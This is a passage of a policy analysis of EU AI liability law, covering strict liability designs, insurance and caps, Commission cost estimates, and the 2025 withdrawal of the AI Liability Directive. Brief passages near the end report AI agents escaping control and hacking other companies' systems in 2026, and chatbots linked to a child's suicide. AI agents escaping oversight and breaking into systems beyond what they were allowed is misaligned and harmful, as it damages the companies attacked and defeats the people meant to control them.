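The resolution Voss drafted in 2020 called for a regulation under which both companies and individuals could claim compensation from the operators of AI systems. Operators of high-risk AI would have been strictly liable, with compulsory insurance and caps on compensation. Operators of other AI would have been liable unless they proved they were not at fault. MEPs adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020).

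Article 5 of the draft regulation that the European Parliament attached to the resolution limited compensation to €2 million for death or injury, and to €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that led to economic loss. Each limit applied to all the victims of one accident together. If an autonomous bus injured eight people and each had losses of €500,000, the operator would owe €2 million instead of €4 million, and each victim would get €250,000. They could still claim more from the manufacturer if the bus was defective.

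Caps on liability help insurers calculate the most they could have to pay, which is useful if the law also requires companies to buy insurance. But under a cap, victims of the worst accidents recover the smallest share of their losses.

### The study of September 2024

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee asked for a second opinion on the Commission's proposal. In the resulting study, Hacker found that the Commission's impact assessment left out options and gave only an abridged analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. The missing options included strict liability with caps and a full reversal of the burden of proof, according to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*.

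The study also considered people whom the directive failed to protect, such as victims of AI systems that the AI Act bans. Suppose an employer illegally uses emotion-reading software, and the software's mistake costs an employee her bonus. Under one of the study's recommendations, she would have to show only that the banned software caused her loss. For other systems, most claimants could obtain evidence by showing that they had suffered damage and that AI was involved, a lower threshold than the plausible claim the directive required.

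MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* summarises the study's arguments for and against strict liability in general. Strict liability would simplify compensation and make companies bear the costs they cause, but it could also discourage small companies from using AI, reduce the supply of beneficial AI, and encourage vexatious lawsuits, especially over immaterial harm. MediaLaws criticises the study for not proposing a way to balance these effects. The criticism is fair, although a cap on liability is one possible compromise.

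### The study of July 2025

The same committee also commissioned Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), which took a clearer position. Bertolini compared four options: withdrawing the directive, adopting it largely as it stood, rewriting it around a specific fault rule for high-risk AI, and replacing it with strict liability for high-risk AI. He judged each option by its effect on national law, its efficiency and its impact on innovation. His ranking rests mainly on legal and economic reasoning, not on new data about companies or accidents.

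Bertolini preferred strict liability, ideally in a regulation, but thought a rewritten fault rule would still be an improvement. He considered the directive as it stood worse than no directive. He expected courts to find it so complicated that they would fall back on familiar national rules, and he thought having it in place would make a better law harder to pass. Agius Saliba wants the directive back, but if Bertolini is right, reviving the old text could harm the cause of AI liability.

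Under his preferred design, victims would first seek compensation from a single operator, the company that controls the AI system and profits from its use. That company could then recover money from others in the supply chain. He also suggested that the law could instead use the AI Act's terms and name the provider and the deployer. This would make the two laws more consistent, but a victim might again face two companies that blame each other.

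Bertolini did not want caps. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the operator would also have to pay for damage to the AI system itself, and would be liable even if it had been careful or nobody could have discovered the defect. It could escape liability for an event beyond anyone's control, and perhaps if the claimant had behaved recklessly.

### Strict liability for software that says no

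Strict liability is fairly simple to apply when a robot hits a stroller, because the robot is never supposed to do that. It is much harder to apply to many of the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment software, which is supposed to reject people. If 200 people apply for one job, 199 will be rejected even if the software works perfectly, and the employer should not have to compensate them all.

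A strict liability law would therefore have to distinguish wrongful rejections from ordinary ones. A court would have to decide whether the software had discriminated against the 54-year-old accountant. She would no longer need to prove carelessness, but she would still need evidence of how the software scored other applicants. Hacker (2022) recognised this problem before he wrote his study for Parliament, and suggested that systems meant to rank and reject people, such as those used for credit scoring, might face only rebuttable presumptions.

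The table compares the main designs. It leaves aside claims that victims could already make under other laws.

| Design | Who pays | What the victim must prove | What a small company that uses AI faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eased proof of fault, as in the withdrawn directive | Whoever was at fault | Fault and damage, with help on evidence and the causal link | No compensation to pay if it was careful, but possibly the cost of defending itself |
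| Reversed burden of proof, as Fernandez proposed for most high-risk AI | The company responsible for the AI, unless it proves that it was careful | Damage, and that the AI caused it | A need for good records |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance, as the European Commission considered | The operator's insurer | That the AI caused the damage | A yearly premium, and no business without cover |
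| Strict liability with insurance and caps, as the European Parliament proposed in 2020 | The operator's insurer, up to the cap | The same | A premium for a risk with a known maximum |
| Strict liability without caps, as Bertolini proposed | The operator, which can recover money from others | The same | The full claim at first, unless it has insurance |

Bertolini's design would do little for Hugging Face and other victims of AI systems outside the AI Act's high-risk list. Fernandez's strict liability for general-purpose AI comes closer to helping them, but it would have to cover models still in testing.

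### How liability can make companies more careful

Besides compensating victims, liability can give companies a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose the cleaning company could fit its robots with better cameras for €40,000 a year. The cameras would cut the yearly chance of an accident that causes €600,000 of harm from 10% to 2%.

The expected harm is €60,000 a year without the cameras (10% of €600,000) and €12,000 with them. The cameras therefore prevent €48,000 worth of harm for €40,000, so the city is better off if the company buys them. Whether it does may depend on the law:

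| Rule | Company's expected yearly cost without cameras | Company's expected yearly cost with cameras | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | €0 | €40,000 | No cameras |
| Fault, and half of victims can prove it | €30,000 | €40,000 | No cameras |
| Fault, and eased proof lets 80% of victims prove it | €48,000 | €40,000 | Cameras |
| Strict liability, and every victim receives compensation | €60,000 | €52,000 | Cameras |

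Under the two fault rules, the table assumes that a court would find the company careless without the cameras and careful with them. The cameras become the cheaper choice once victims can prove fault in more than two-thirds of accidents. The best economic argument for a law like the withdrawn directive is therefore that, by making fault easier to prove, the EU could change what companies do before anyone gets hurt.

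Strict liability doesn't automatically create a stronger incentive. The cameras save the company money only if it expects to compensate victims in more than five out of six accidents, because it also has to pay for accidents that happen despite the cameras. Compensation should reach that level more easily when victims don't have to prove fault. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to consider precautions that a judge might never think of, such as sending fewer robots into crowded streets.

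The calculation shows only how liability could improve safety. Bertolini found no evidence that product liability leads companies to invest more in safety, and he gave more credit to safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputation. He noted that few victims had sued under the 1985 directive and even fewer had won. A law would have little effect on companies that rarely expected to pay under it, so the directive's record is weak evidence of how they would respond to a law that victims could actually use. Bertolini's case for strict liability rests on compensation and lower legal costs, so it would hold even if deterrence were weak.

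### When the incentive fails

If the cleaning company's assets are worth €300,000, a €600,000 accident bankrupts it and the victims receive only half of what they are owed. Because the company can't lose more than it owns, its expected cost without cameras is only €30,000 a year, even under strict liability, compared with €46,000 with cameras, so it saves money by taking the risk of going without them.

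Compulsory insurance can solve this problem, because the insurer pays the full €600,000. If the insurer charges €60,000 a year for a fleet without the cameras and €12,000 for a fleet with them, the company again has a reason to buy them. But the insurer has to know which cameras the robots have and how much they reduce the risk. If it charges every cleaning company the same premium, victims still receive their money, but the companies lose this reason to buy the cameras.

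A cap on liability weakens a company's incentive to prevent very large accidents, just as a lack of assets does. A company that can never owe more than €2 million has less reason to prevent an accident that would cause €20 million in harm.

Some AI risks may also be difficult to insure because many accidents could happen at once. An insurer might have 10,000 customers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of an AI accident that costs €50,000. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or €500,000. But if all the customers use the same model, one bad update could cause 10,000 accidents at once and cost €500 million. The average yearly cost may be the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. Car insurers rarely face this problem because car accidents are mostly independent of one another.

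The European Commission rejected strict liability for all AI partly because it was unsure whether insurers could cover so many different uses. It was more optimistic that they could cover existing risks and liability under narrower rules. Insurers told it that general liability policies already covered many AI accidents, and Munich Re, a large German insurer, was selling a policy that guaranteed the performance of AI systems. Insurers also said they lacked data on AI accidents, which the Commission expected to raise premiums only temporarily.

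In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. This weakens the assumption that ordinary policies will keep covering AI risks without much difficulty, though it does not show that European companies have lost their cover.

Strict liability can also make people too cautious. In the earlier example of tumour detection, a program missed 2% of tumours and radiologists missed 4%, which is 20 and 40 misses among 1,000 patients with tumours. Suppose a hospital had to compensate every patient whose tumour the program missed, but only patients whose radiologist had been careless, say five of the 40. The hospital would pay less compensation if it used radiologists, even though they would miss 20 more tumours. The Commission saw that strict liability for AI might be hard to justify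 where a conventional technology doing the same job faced only fault-based liability. This is a reason to reserve strict liability for activities that create unusual danger, or to apply the same rule to AI and the alternative it would replace.

### The Commission's estimates

The Commission estimated how each option would affect insurance premiums and the cost of a lawsuit:

| | Eased proof of fault | Eased proof plus strict liability for some AI | The same plus compulsory insurance |
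|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in liability premiums across the EU, per year | €5.35 million to €16.1 million | €8.89 million to €26.82 million | €12.44 million to €37.57 million |
| Saving for a victim on proving the claim, per case | About €2,000 | About €2,500 | About €2,500 |
| Extra defence costs for a company, per case | €200 to €1,600 | €100 to €1,500 | €100 to €1,500 |

The extra premiums look tiny compared with the €42 billion that European companies and individuals paid for general liability insurance in 2019. Even €37.57 million would have increased that total by less than 0.1%. Strict liability would also make each case slightly cheaper to defend than easing the burden of proof would, because neither side would have to pay experts to argue about carelessness.

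The European Commission expected that easing the burden of proof for victims would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market, because companies would face less legal uncertainty and consumers would trust AI more. If these numbers were reliable, opponents would have little basis for objecting to the cost.

These figures are not very reliable. The Commission admitted that it could hardly quantify most effects, because the technology was new and there were few products or accidents to study. It based its premium estimates on an assumption that easing the burden of proof would raise the AI-related share of premiums by 15%. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the table. The assessment puts AI-related premiums at between €10.57 million and €32.21 million, so a 15% rise would add between €1.6 million and €4.8 million, less than a third of the increase in the table.

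A larger problem is that the benefit estimate relied partly on strict liability, which the Commission had decided not to propose. The Commission assumed that its proposal would add 5% to the part of the AI market affected by legal uncertainty. It took that percentage from a study of six kinds of AI product, including delivery robots and medical diagnosis. The study had estimated how much cross-border trade would grow from combining strict liability with easing the burden of proof, but the Commission proposed only to ease the burden of proof.

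The Commission's quality control body criticised this kind of reasoning before publication. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) found that officials had "not sufficiently argued and substantiated" the conclusion that benefits for businesses would exceed costs. The supporting study had not modelled the options in the report, and the conclusion seemed to contradict what businesses had said. The board told officials to be more open about the limits of their estimates. The published version discusses those limits at length but keeps the same headline figures.

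The lack of data also made it harder to judge whether new rules were needed at all. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that generally favours open markets, criticised the parallel reform of product liability. It quoted an official report that said problems of proof with new technology "have not yet appeared in national courts". That was a reasonable objection to a forecast of many failed claims. However, there may have been few court cases either because AI had harmed few people or because its victims had found it too hard to sue.

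Supporters have cited less reliable estimates than the Commission's. Zenner, Voss's adviser in the European Parliament, said in June 2025 that an overhaul of civil liability could add up to €498.3 billion to the EU economy by 2030. The figure comes from a 2020 study by Parliament's research service. The Commission had considered almost the same number, which includes gains from fewer accidents and better health, but called such estimates inconclusive and noted that they did not refer to a defined set of measures. Zenner's figure is roughly 450 times the Commission's highest estimate for its own proposal, so it is weak evidence for any particular law.

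### Would liability rules hold European companies back?

Investment figures support Kokalari's worry that European AI companies are falling behind. Nannini (2025) reports in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that private investment in AI in 2023 was about $67 billion in the United States and $8 billion in Europe. A start-up with little money has more to fear from a lawsuit than Google does, and may need a lawyer and insurance before it has its first large customer.

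But AI liability law is unlikely to explain that gap, because the EU had not adopted any. American companies took the lead even though US juries can award punitive damages far above a victim's losses. European liability rules would also not give foreign companies a direct legal advantage in Europe, since they would be liable there too. However, a European start-up that sells only in Europe would have a larger share of its business under the new rules.

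Supporters argue that the present law already burdens companies that sell across the EU, because they have to deal with 27 sets of national rules. Nannini argues that this hurts start-ups most, because large foreign companies can afford the lawyers. Bertolini worries that the burden will grow as governments pass their own AI laws. When he wrote, Germany had already legislated on automated driving and Italy was considering an AI bill.

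This argument is also incomplete. Companies already sell kettles, cars and conventional software under 27 national fault laws, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked why differences between these laws justified a measure for AI alone. Nannini's paper is a policy analysis and does not measure how many sales or investments companies lose because of these differences. The withdrawn directive would have left most of the differences in place, so legal certainty is a better reason to adopt a uniform regulation than to revive the directive.

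Businesses seem to object less to strict liability when the rules are the same across the EU. In the Commission's consultation, 70% of them opposed strict liability as an EU minimum that countries could exceed, while 42% opposed a version that would be identical in every country. Only nine small companies answered individually, and nearly all of them supported strict liability. Associations of small businesses were evenly split.

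A 2020 survey for the Commission found that liability was the most important external obstacle for companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started, with 43% citing it. Both sides can use this result, because some of these companies may want to know what the rules are, while others may simply not want to pay compensation. Zenner, writing for CEPA, warns that unless the EU adopts common liability rules, AI products could become more expensive in Europe and companies could delay releasing them. Opponents of common rules predict much the same effects if the EU adopts them.

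### Protecting small companies that buy AI

Strict liability for operators could worsen the problem that Zenner sees in developers' contracts with small customers. The cleaning company would have to pay for the baby's injury even if the vision software had caused the accident, and its contract with the supplier might stop it from recovering the money.

To address the problem, the 2024 study suggested a presumption that every liable company in the chain bears an equal share, and a ban on contract terms that remove or greatly weaken a smaller company's right to recover money, according to LexBlog. If the cleaning company, the robot's manufacturer and the software developer were all liable for the €90,000, each would bear €30,000 in the end, saving the cleaning company €60,000 compared with paying alone. Linklaters called some of the study's ideas, especially strict liability and the move to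 a regulation, "extremely far-reaching and controversial".

These protections could harm the companies they are supposed to help. A developer that earns €200 a month from a start-up may be unwilling to accept a share of a €2 million claim. It could raise its price or refuse to supply companies that work in medicine or transport.

Something similar has happened with medical implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, whose work the Commission cites, studied American suppliers of the plastics used in implants. When the suppliers' risk of being sued rose sharply around 1990, their customers, the implant makers, patented far fewer new implants. But in another study, Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical devices also fell when American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits are more eager to buy safer devices.

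Both results are relevant to the design of an AI liability law, although they concern medical devices rather than AI models. Holding the hospital or the cleaning company liable can create demand for safer systems. Holding a supplier liable can encourage it to make its model safer, but can also lead it to drop small customers whose business is not worth the risk. A cap on the supplier's share, or insurance that covers the whole chain, would reduce that danger but also weaken the supplier's incentive to improve safety.

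## Why did the last proposal fail, and could a new one pass?

Any of these designs would need a proposal from the Commission and the approval of both Parliament and the Council. The AI Liability Directive spent three years in that process without a vote by the full Parliament or by ministers.

### Three years without a vote

Much of the delay came from waiting for the AI Act's final wording. That wait lasted until July 2024, when the Commission sent its updated liability proposal, 22 months after the original. By then Parliament and the Council had agreed on the new Product Liability Directive. Governments that had just accepted that directive, which covers AI products, had less reason to want a second liability law.

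In written comments their governments published in October 2024, Denmark asked for a narrower directive, while Belgium and the Netherlands worried that the proposed one would do too little for victims. A concession to one side would have annoyed the other.

The talks were slow but had not stopped for good. Agence Europe's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* reported that the directive had been on hold for a time while Hungary chaired the Council's meetings, but that Poland, which took over in January 2025, made it a priority. MLex's *Timeline of EU’s AI Liability Directive takes shape* was gloomier, describing the file as "languishing in the Council".

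According to the European Parliament, its legal affairs committee discussed the directive in December 2024 and held a hearing on 30 January 2025. Voss, the rapporteur, planned to start a six-week consultation on 3 February, publish his draft report in June and get the directive through Parliament by February 2026. On 11 February, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. In an annex to its work programme, it gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

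In the debate of early 2025, Voss said that MEPs would consider dropping the directive if they could not create added value for businesses, consumers or governments, Agence Europe reported. But he was furious when the Commission dropped it itself. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission had "caved" to technology companies that were "terrified" of being held accountable. He also rejected the argument that the AI Act made the directive unnecessary.

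Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* describes a letter that Voss then wrote with the Socialist Benifei to von der Leyen, Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner. They asked the Commission to update the directive and include it in the package of digital simplification measures due at the end of 2025. The request was shrewd because it presented common liability rules as a form of simplification. But the package the Commission presented that November proposed postponing duties under the AI Act and did not bring back the directive.

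### The committee votes

Parliament's internal market committee had meanwhile weakened Voss's position. On 20 May 2025 its members voted 32 to 15 for an opinion that rejected the directive and called it premature, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a group to the right of the EPP, drafted the opinion. He had rejected the text before the Commission announced its withdrawal.

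Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion* summarises the committee's objections to the directive. The committee considered it redundant after the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive, and criticised the Commission for relying on hypothetical scenarios instead of market data. It also feared that the directive would deter innovation and encourage predatory litigation.

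The complaint about data was fair, but the claim that the proposal was redundant was too broad, because some losses fall under neither law. Little evidence supported the fear that the proposal would lead to predatory lawsuits.

The vote count is also consistent with Renew members mostly opposing the directive or abstaining, though it cannot show how each member voted. Committees roughly mirror the full Parliament, where the Socialists and Democrats, the Greens and the Left together hold 32% of seats as of December 2026. The directive received 15 of 47 votes, which is also 32%. If Renew had joined those three groups, it would have received about 20.

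The opinion did not bind the legal affairs committee, which could still have asked Parliament to adopt the directive. The Commission ended that possibility on 6 October 2025 by publishing the formal withdrawal in the EU's Official Journal (notice C/2025/5423).

Parliament could have asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal. In a 2015 case over a different proposal, the Court ruled that the Commission may withdraw a proposal but must give its reasons and, if another institution sues, support them with evidence. Parliament might have argued that nobody could foresee the outcome of negotiations that had barely restarted. On 3 December 2025, however, the legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to sue, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. An institution has about two months to bring such a case,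 so the committee's decision effectively ruled out a challenge.

A victory in court would only have restored the 2022 text, which Bertolini had told the same committee was worse than no directive. The refusal therefore does not amount to a vote against AI liability rules.

### Deadlock, simplification or American pressure?

Some good evidence supports the Commission's official explanation. The directive had made little progress in the Council in more than two years, governments disagreed about its basic design, and the internal market committee's later vote showed that it was in trouble in Parliament too. Síkela repeated this explanation in October 2026 when he blamed reluctance in the Council.

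But the Commission predicted a deadlock before the negotiators had really tested whether they could agree. They had spent most of the time waiting for the AI Act, and the Commission announced its plan to withdraw the proposal only seven months after the text was updated. Poland wanted to continue, and Voss had a timetable. The announcement also made it harder to find out whether the prediction was right, since governments had little reason to compromise on a text that was about to be withdrawn.

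The drive to simplify EU law helps explain why the Commission didn't wait longer. It presented the same work programme as a way to reduce administrative burdens, and von der Leyen had just told an AI summit in Paris that "we have to cut red tape". Stanciuc attributes the withdrawal to this drive, while Paolo Sasdelli, an adviser at the law firm Bird & Bird, gives both reasons in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

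The directive was a slightly odd target for simplification. It would not have required companies to file reports or apply for permits, though the threat of disclosure might have led them to keep more records. In the same speech in Paris, von der Leyen praised the AI Act for replacing 27 national regulations with a single set of safety rules. Voss makes almost the same argument for a European liability law.

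Voss attributes the withdrawal to lobbying. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, welcomed the withdrawal, IAPP reported. This shows that large technology companies got something they wanted, but not that they caused it. Internal Commission documents might show whether they did. After asking for official documents several times, Tiemo Wölken, a German Socialist, announced legal action in July 2025 over the Commission's lack of transparency, according to Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive*. His case cannot bring the directive back, even if he wins.

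The evidence for direct American pressure, which Van Sparrentak suspects, is weaker. US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, and the Commission published its work programme that evening. The Commission can hardly have rewritten its plans for the year in those few hours. ITPro also doubted that the withdrawal was a reaction to Vance, and thought the Commission wanted to attract investment and support European developers. American views may have influenced the Commission earlier and less visibly, through companies or diplomats.

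The most likely explanation combines the first two. The directive was struggling, and a Commission that had promised to cut regulation had little reason to put political effort into saving it. If so, a better draft could pass only if the Commission saw a liability law as part of its competitiveness policy or faced a majority in Parliament that it could not easily ignore.

### What Parliament can demand

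Parliament can formally request a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, but the Commission can refuse. Von der Leyen promised in 2019 to answer such requests with legislation, within the limits of EU powers and good law-making. The Commission still decides what to propose, as its modest response to the 2020 resolution showed.

A request would probably begin in the legal affairs committee, which would need permission from the leaders of the political groups to draft it. If the leaders cannot agree, each casts as many votes as their group has members. Divisions within the EPP wouldn't help supporters at this stage, because its leader would cast all 185 of the group's votes, including Voss's. Together, the EPP and the three groups to its right could block the request.

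It does help them in the plenary, where members vote individually. The table shows how many EPP votes a request would need if every other supporter turns up and nobody from the groups to the EPP's right supports it.

| Supporters outside the EPP | Seats | EPP votes needed to reach 361 | Share of the EPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats, Greens | 188 | 173 | 94% |
| The same, plus the Left | 233 | 128 | 69% |
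| The same, plus half of Renew | 272 | 89 | 48% |
| The same, plus all of Renew | 311 | 50 | 27% |

Without any EPP votes, supporters would fall short with 338 votes, even if they also won over the 27 seats that belong to neither these groups nor those on the right. With the whole EPP, they could pass a request even without Renew, because the EPP, the Socialists and Democrats and the Greens have 373 seats between them.

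Fifty EPP votes may be hard to win, even for a member as experienced as Voss. His closest colleagues, Germany's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies, won only 29 seats in 2024. If he persuaded all of them, he would still need 21 members from other countries.

A formal request needs 361 votes however many members attend, so absences make it harder to pass. About 90% of MEPs took part in each of the two plenary votes on the AI omnibus in 2026. If one in ten members of every group stayed away, the number of supporters would fall from 311 to 280. They would then need 81 EPP votes, about half of the EPP members present, which would require something close to the group's official backing.

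Passing a law is easier in this respect. Parliament needs only a majority of the votes cast to adopt its position on a Commission proposal at first reading, so abstentions lower the number of votes needed. Suppose all 720 members attend, the 311 vote in favour and all other members outside the EPP vote against. If 99 EPP members abstain and the other 86 vote against, the proposal passes by 311 to 310 with no EPP votes in favour. A formal request with the same result would fall 50 votes short.

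EPP members who are unsure about liability could therefore let a law pass without voting for it, but they would have to vote for a request. Parliament's 2020 resolution was a request of this kind, and it passed by such a wide margin that most of the EPP must have supported it. That vote came before the AI Act and the simplification drive, and many of the members have since been replaced.

The Socialists and Democrats could also bargain for a proposal if they and Renew resume the coalition talks with the EPP that they suspended in November. They could offer to support something the EPP wants more in return for a liability law. This could achieve more than a formal request because von der Leyen depends on all three groups.

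### What governments might accept

A new proposal would need the Council's approval as well as a majority in Parliament. In the Council, at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, France, Italy and the Netherlands all questioned or criticised parts of the withdrawn directive, and together they have about 40% of the population.

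The directive might still have passed, because a government that criticises a draft may vote for an improved version. Several of the seven governments wanted more help for victims. If either France or Italy had changed sides, the other six would have represented too few people to block the directive by themselves.

Satisfying both France and Italy with the same text would be hard, though perhaps not impossible. France seemed to want a law that opened up records about general-purpose models, and Italy one that required claimants to present stronger evidence first. A law that did both could give each of them something. Unless Italy's government has changed its mind since 2024, it would probably not support Bertolini's strict liability, because it was wary of even a disguised form of it.

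More recently, governments have favoured lighter rules for AI. In June 2026 the Council gave final approval to the AI omnibus (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The omnibus is only weak evidence about how the Council would vote on liability, because a minister can want to delay paperwork for AI companies and still want them to pay for accidents. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July may also have changed some governments' views.

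### Signs of a new proposal

The Commission promised to assess a new proposal but set no deadline. In 2025 Lagodinsky said its "vague hints" about future legal approaches were little comfort to businesses that needed certainty. The Commission's plans for next year give supporters little more reason to expect a proposal.

The European Commission published its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) on 4 November 2026, less than two weeks after the Strasbourg debate. The opening mentions "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" in the same sentence as Russian attacks and extreme drought. The chapter on the economy commits the Commission to supporting industrial AI, computing and the creative sectors, but includes no liability law.

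The wider programme is not encouraging either. The number of new initiatives fell from 38 for 2026 to 23 for 2027, according to Anurag Deb and Méabh McManus, researchers at the Northern Ireland Assembly (*European Commission Work Programme 2027*, 2026). The Commission also decided to withdraw 18 more proposals (Bonini, *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, 2026). It says it is withdrawing initiatives that lack enough support in Parliament and the Council, much the same reason it gave for abandoning the AI Liability Directive.

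Liability rules could still become part of a planned package on digital transformation, simplification and copyright, which Deb and McManus expect in the first quarter of 2027. Voss and Benifei could repeat their 2025 suggestion and present a common liability law as simplification. The Commission ignored that suggestion then, but that was before AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

MEPs have also used written questions to press the Commission. Soares cites question E-10-2026-003743 as a call to revive the directive. Such questions can oblige the Commission to explain itself, but not to propose anything.

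Renew's seminar on chatbots and children on 10 November is a more interesting sign because supporters need Renew's votes. The main speaker was Megan Garcia, an American lawyer who believes that chatbots contributed to her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. Renew Europe recalled the Commission's promise to assess a new liability proposal and said the assessment should consider, among other questions, how easily families could seek redress.

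McNamara, a member of Renew, said at the seminar that parents may see what a chatbot told their child but find it much harder to learn how the company designed it to respond. He wanted the people who made those design choices to explain how they had tested for the risks. A court order to disclose evidence would help with this problem, but he did not ask for one. The seminar was mainly about the proposed EU KIDS Act, which would require companies to protect children from chatbot features likely to create emotional dependency.

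That law and the Digital Fairness Act offer supporters another route. The Commission proposed the act, a consumer protection law, on 11 November, according to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. MEPs can amend a proposal already before them without waiting for the Commission to make a new one. They could try to add disclosure of evidence for parents or consumers, if the amendments fit the subject of the law. But this would not help Hugging Face or other companies harmed by an escaped agent.

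The Commission has focused on enforcement and diplomacy in responding to escaped agents. Virkkunen said in November that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, and that the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. The open letter on AI safety to EU leaders had similar priorities. Its requests also included an international board but not liability rules, according to Uuk's summary of the letter.

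Supporters of a separate law have little time to pass one before the next European elections in June 2029. The new Product Liability Directive took about 25 months from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose the law by about March 2027 for Parliament to finish before it stops work in the spring of 2029. A formal request from Parliament is probably too slow, because the Commission took 23 months to answer the one from 2020. The next Parliament could continue with an unfinished proposal, but its members might have different views.

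The EU can move faster when governments and the EPP want it to. The AI omnibus took effect eight months after the Commission proposed it, but lawmakers faced a deadline because some of the duties it postponed would otherwise have started in August 2026. No similar deadline would force governments to agree on a liability law.
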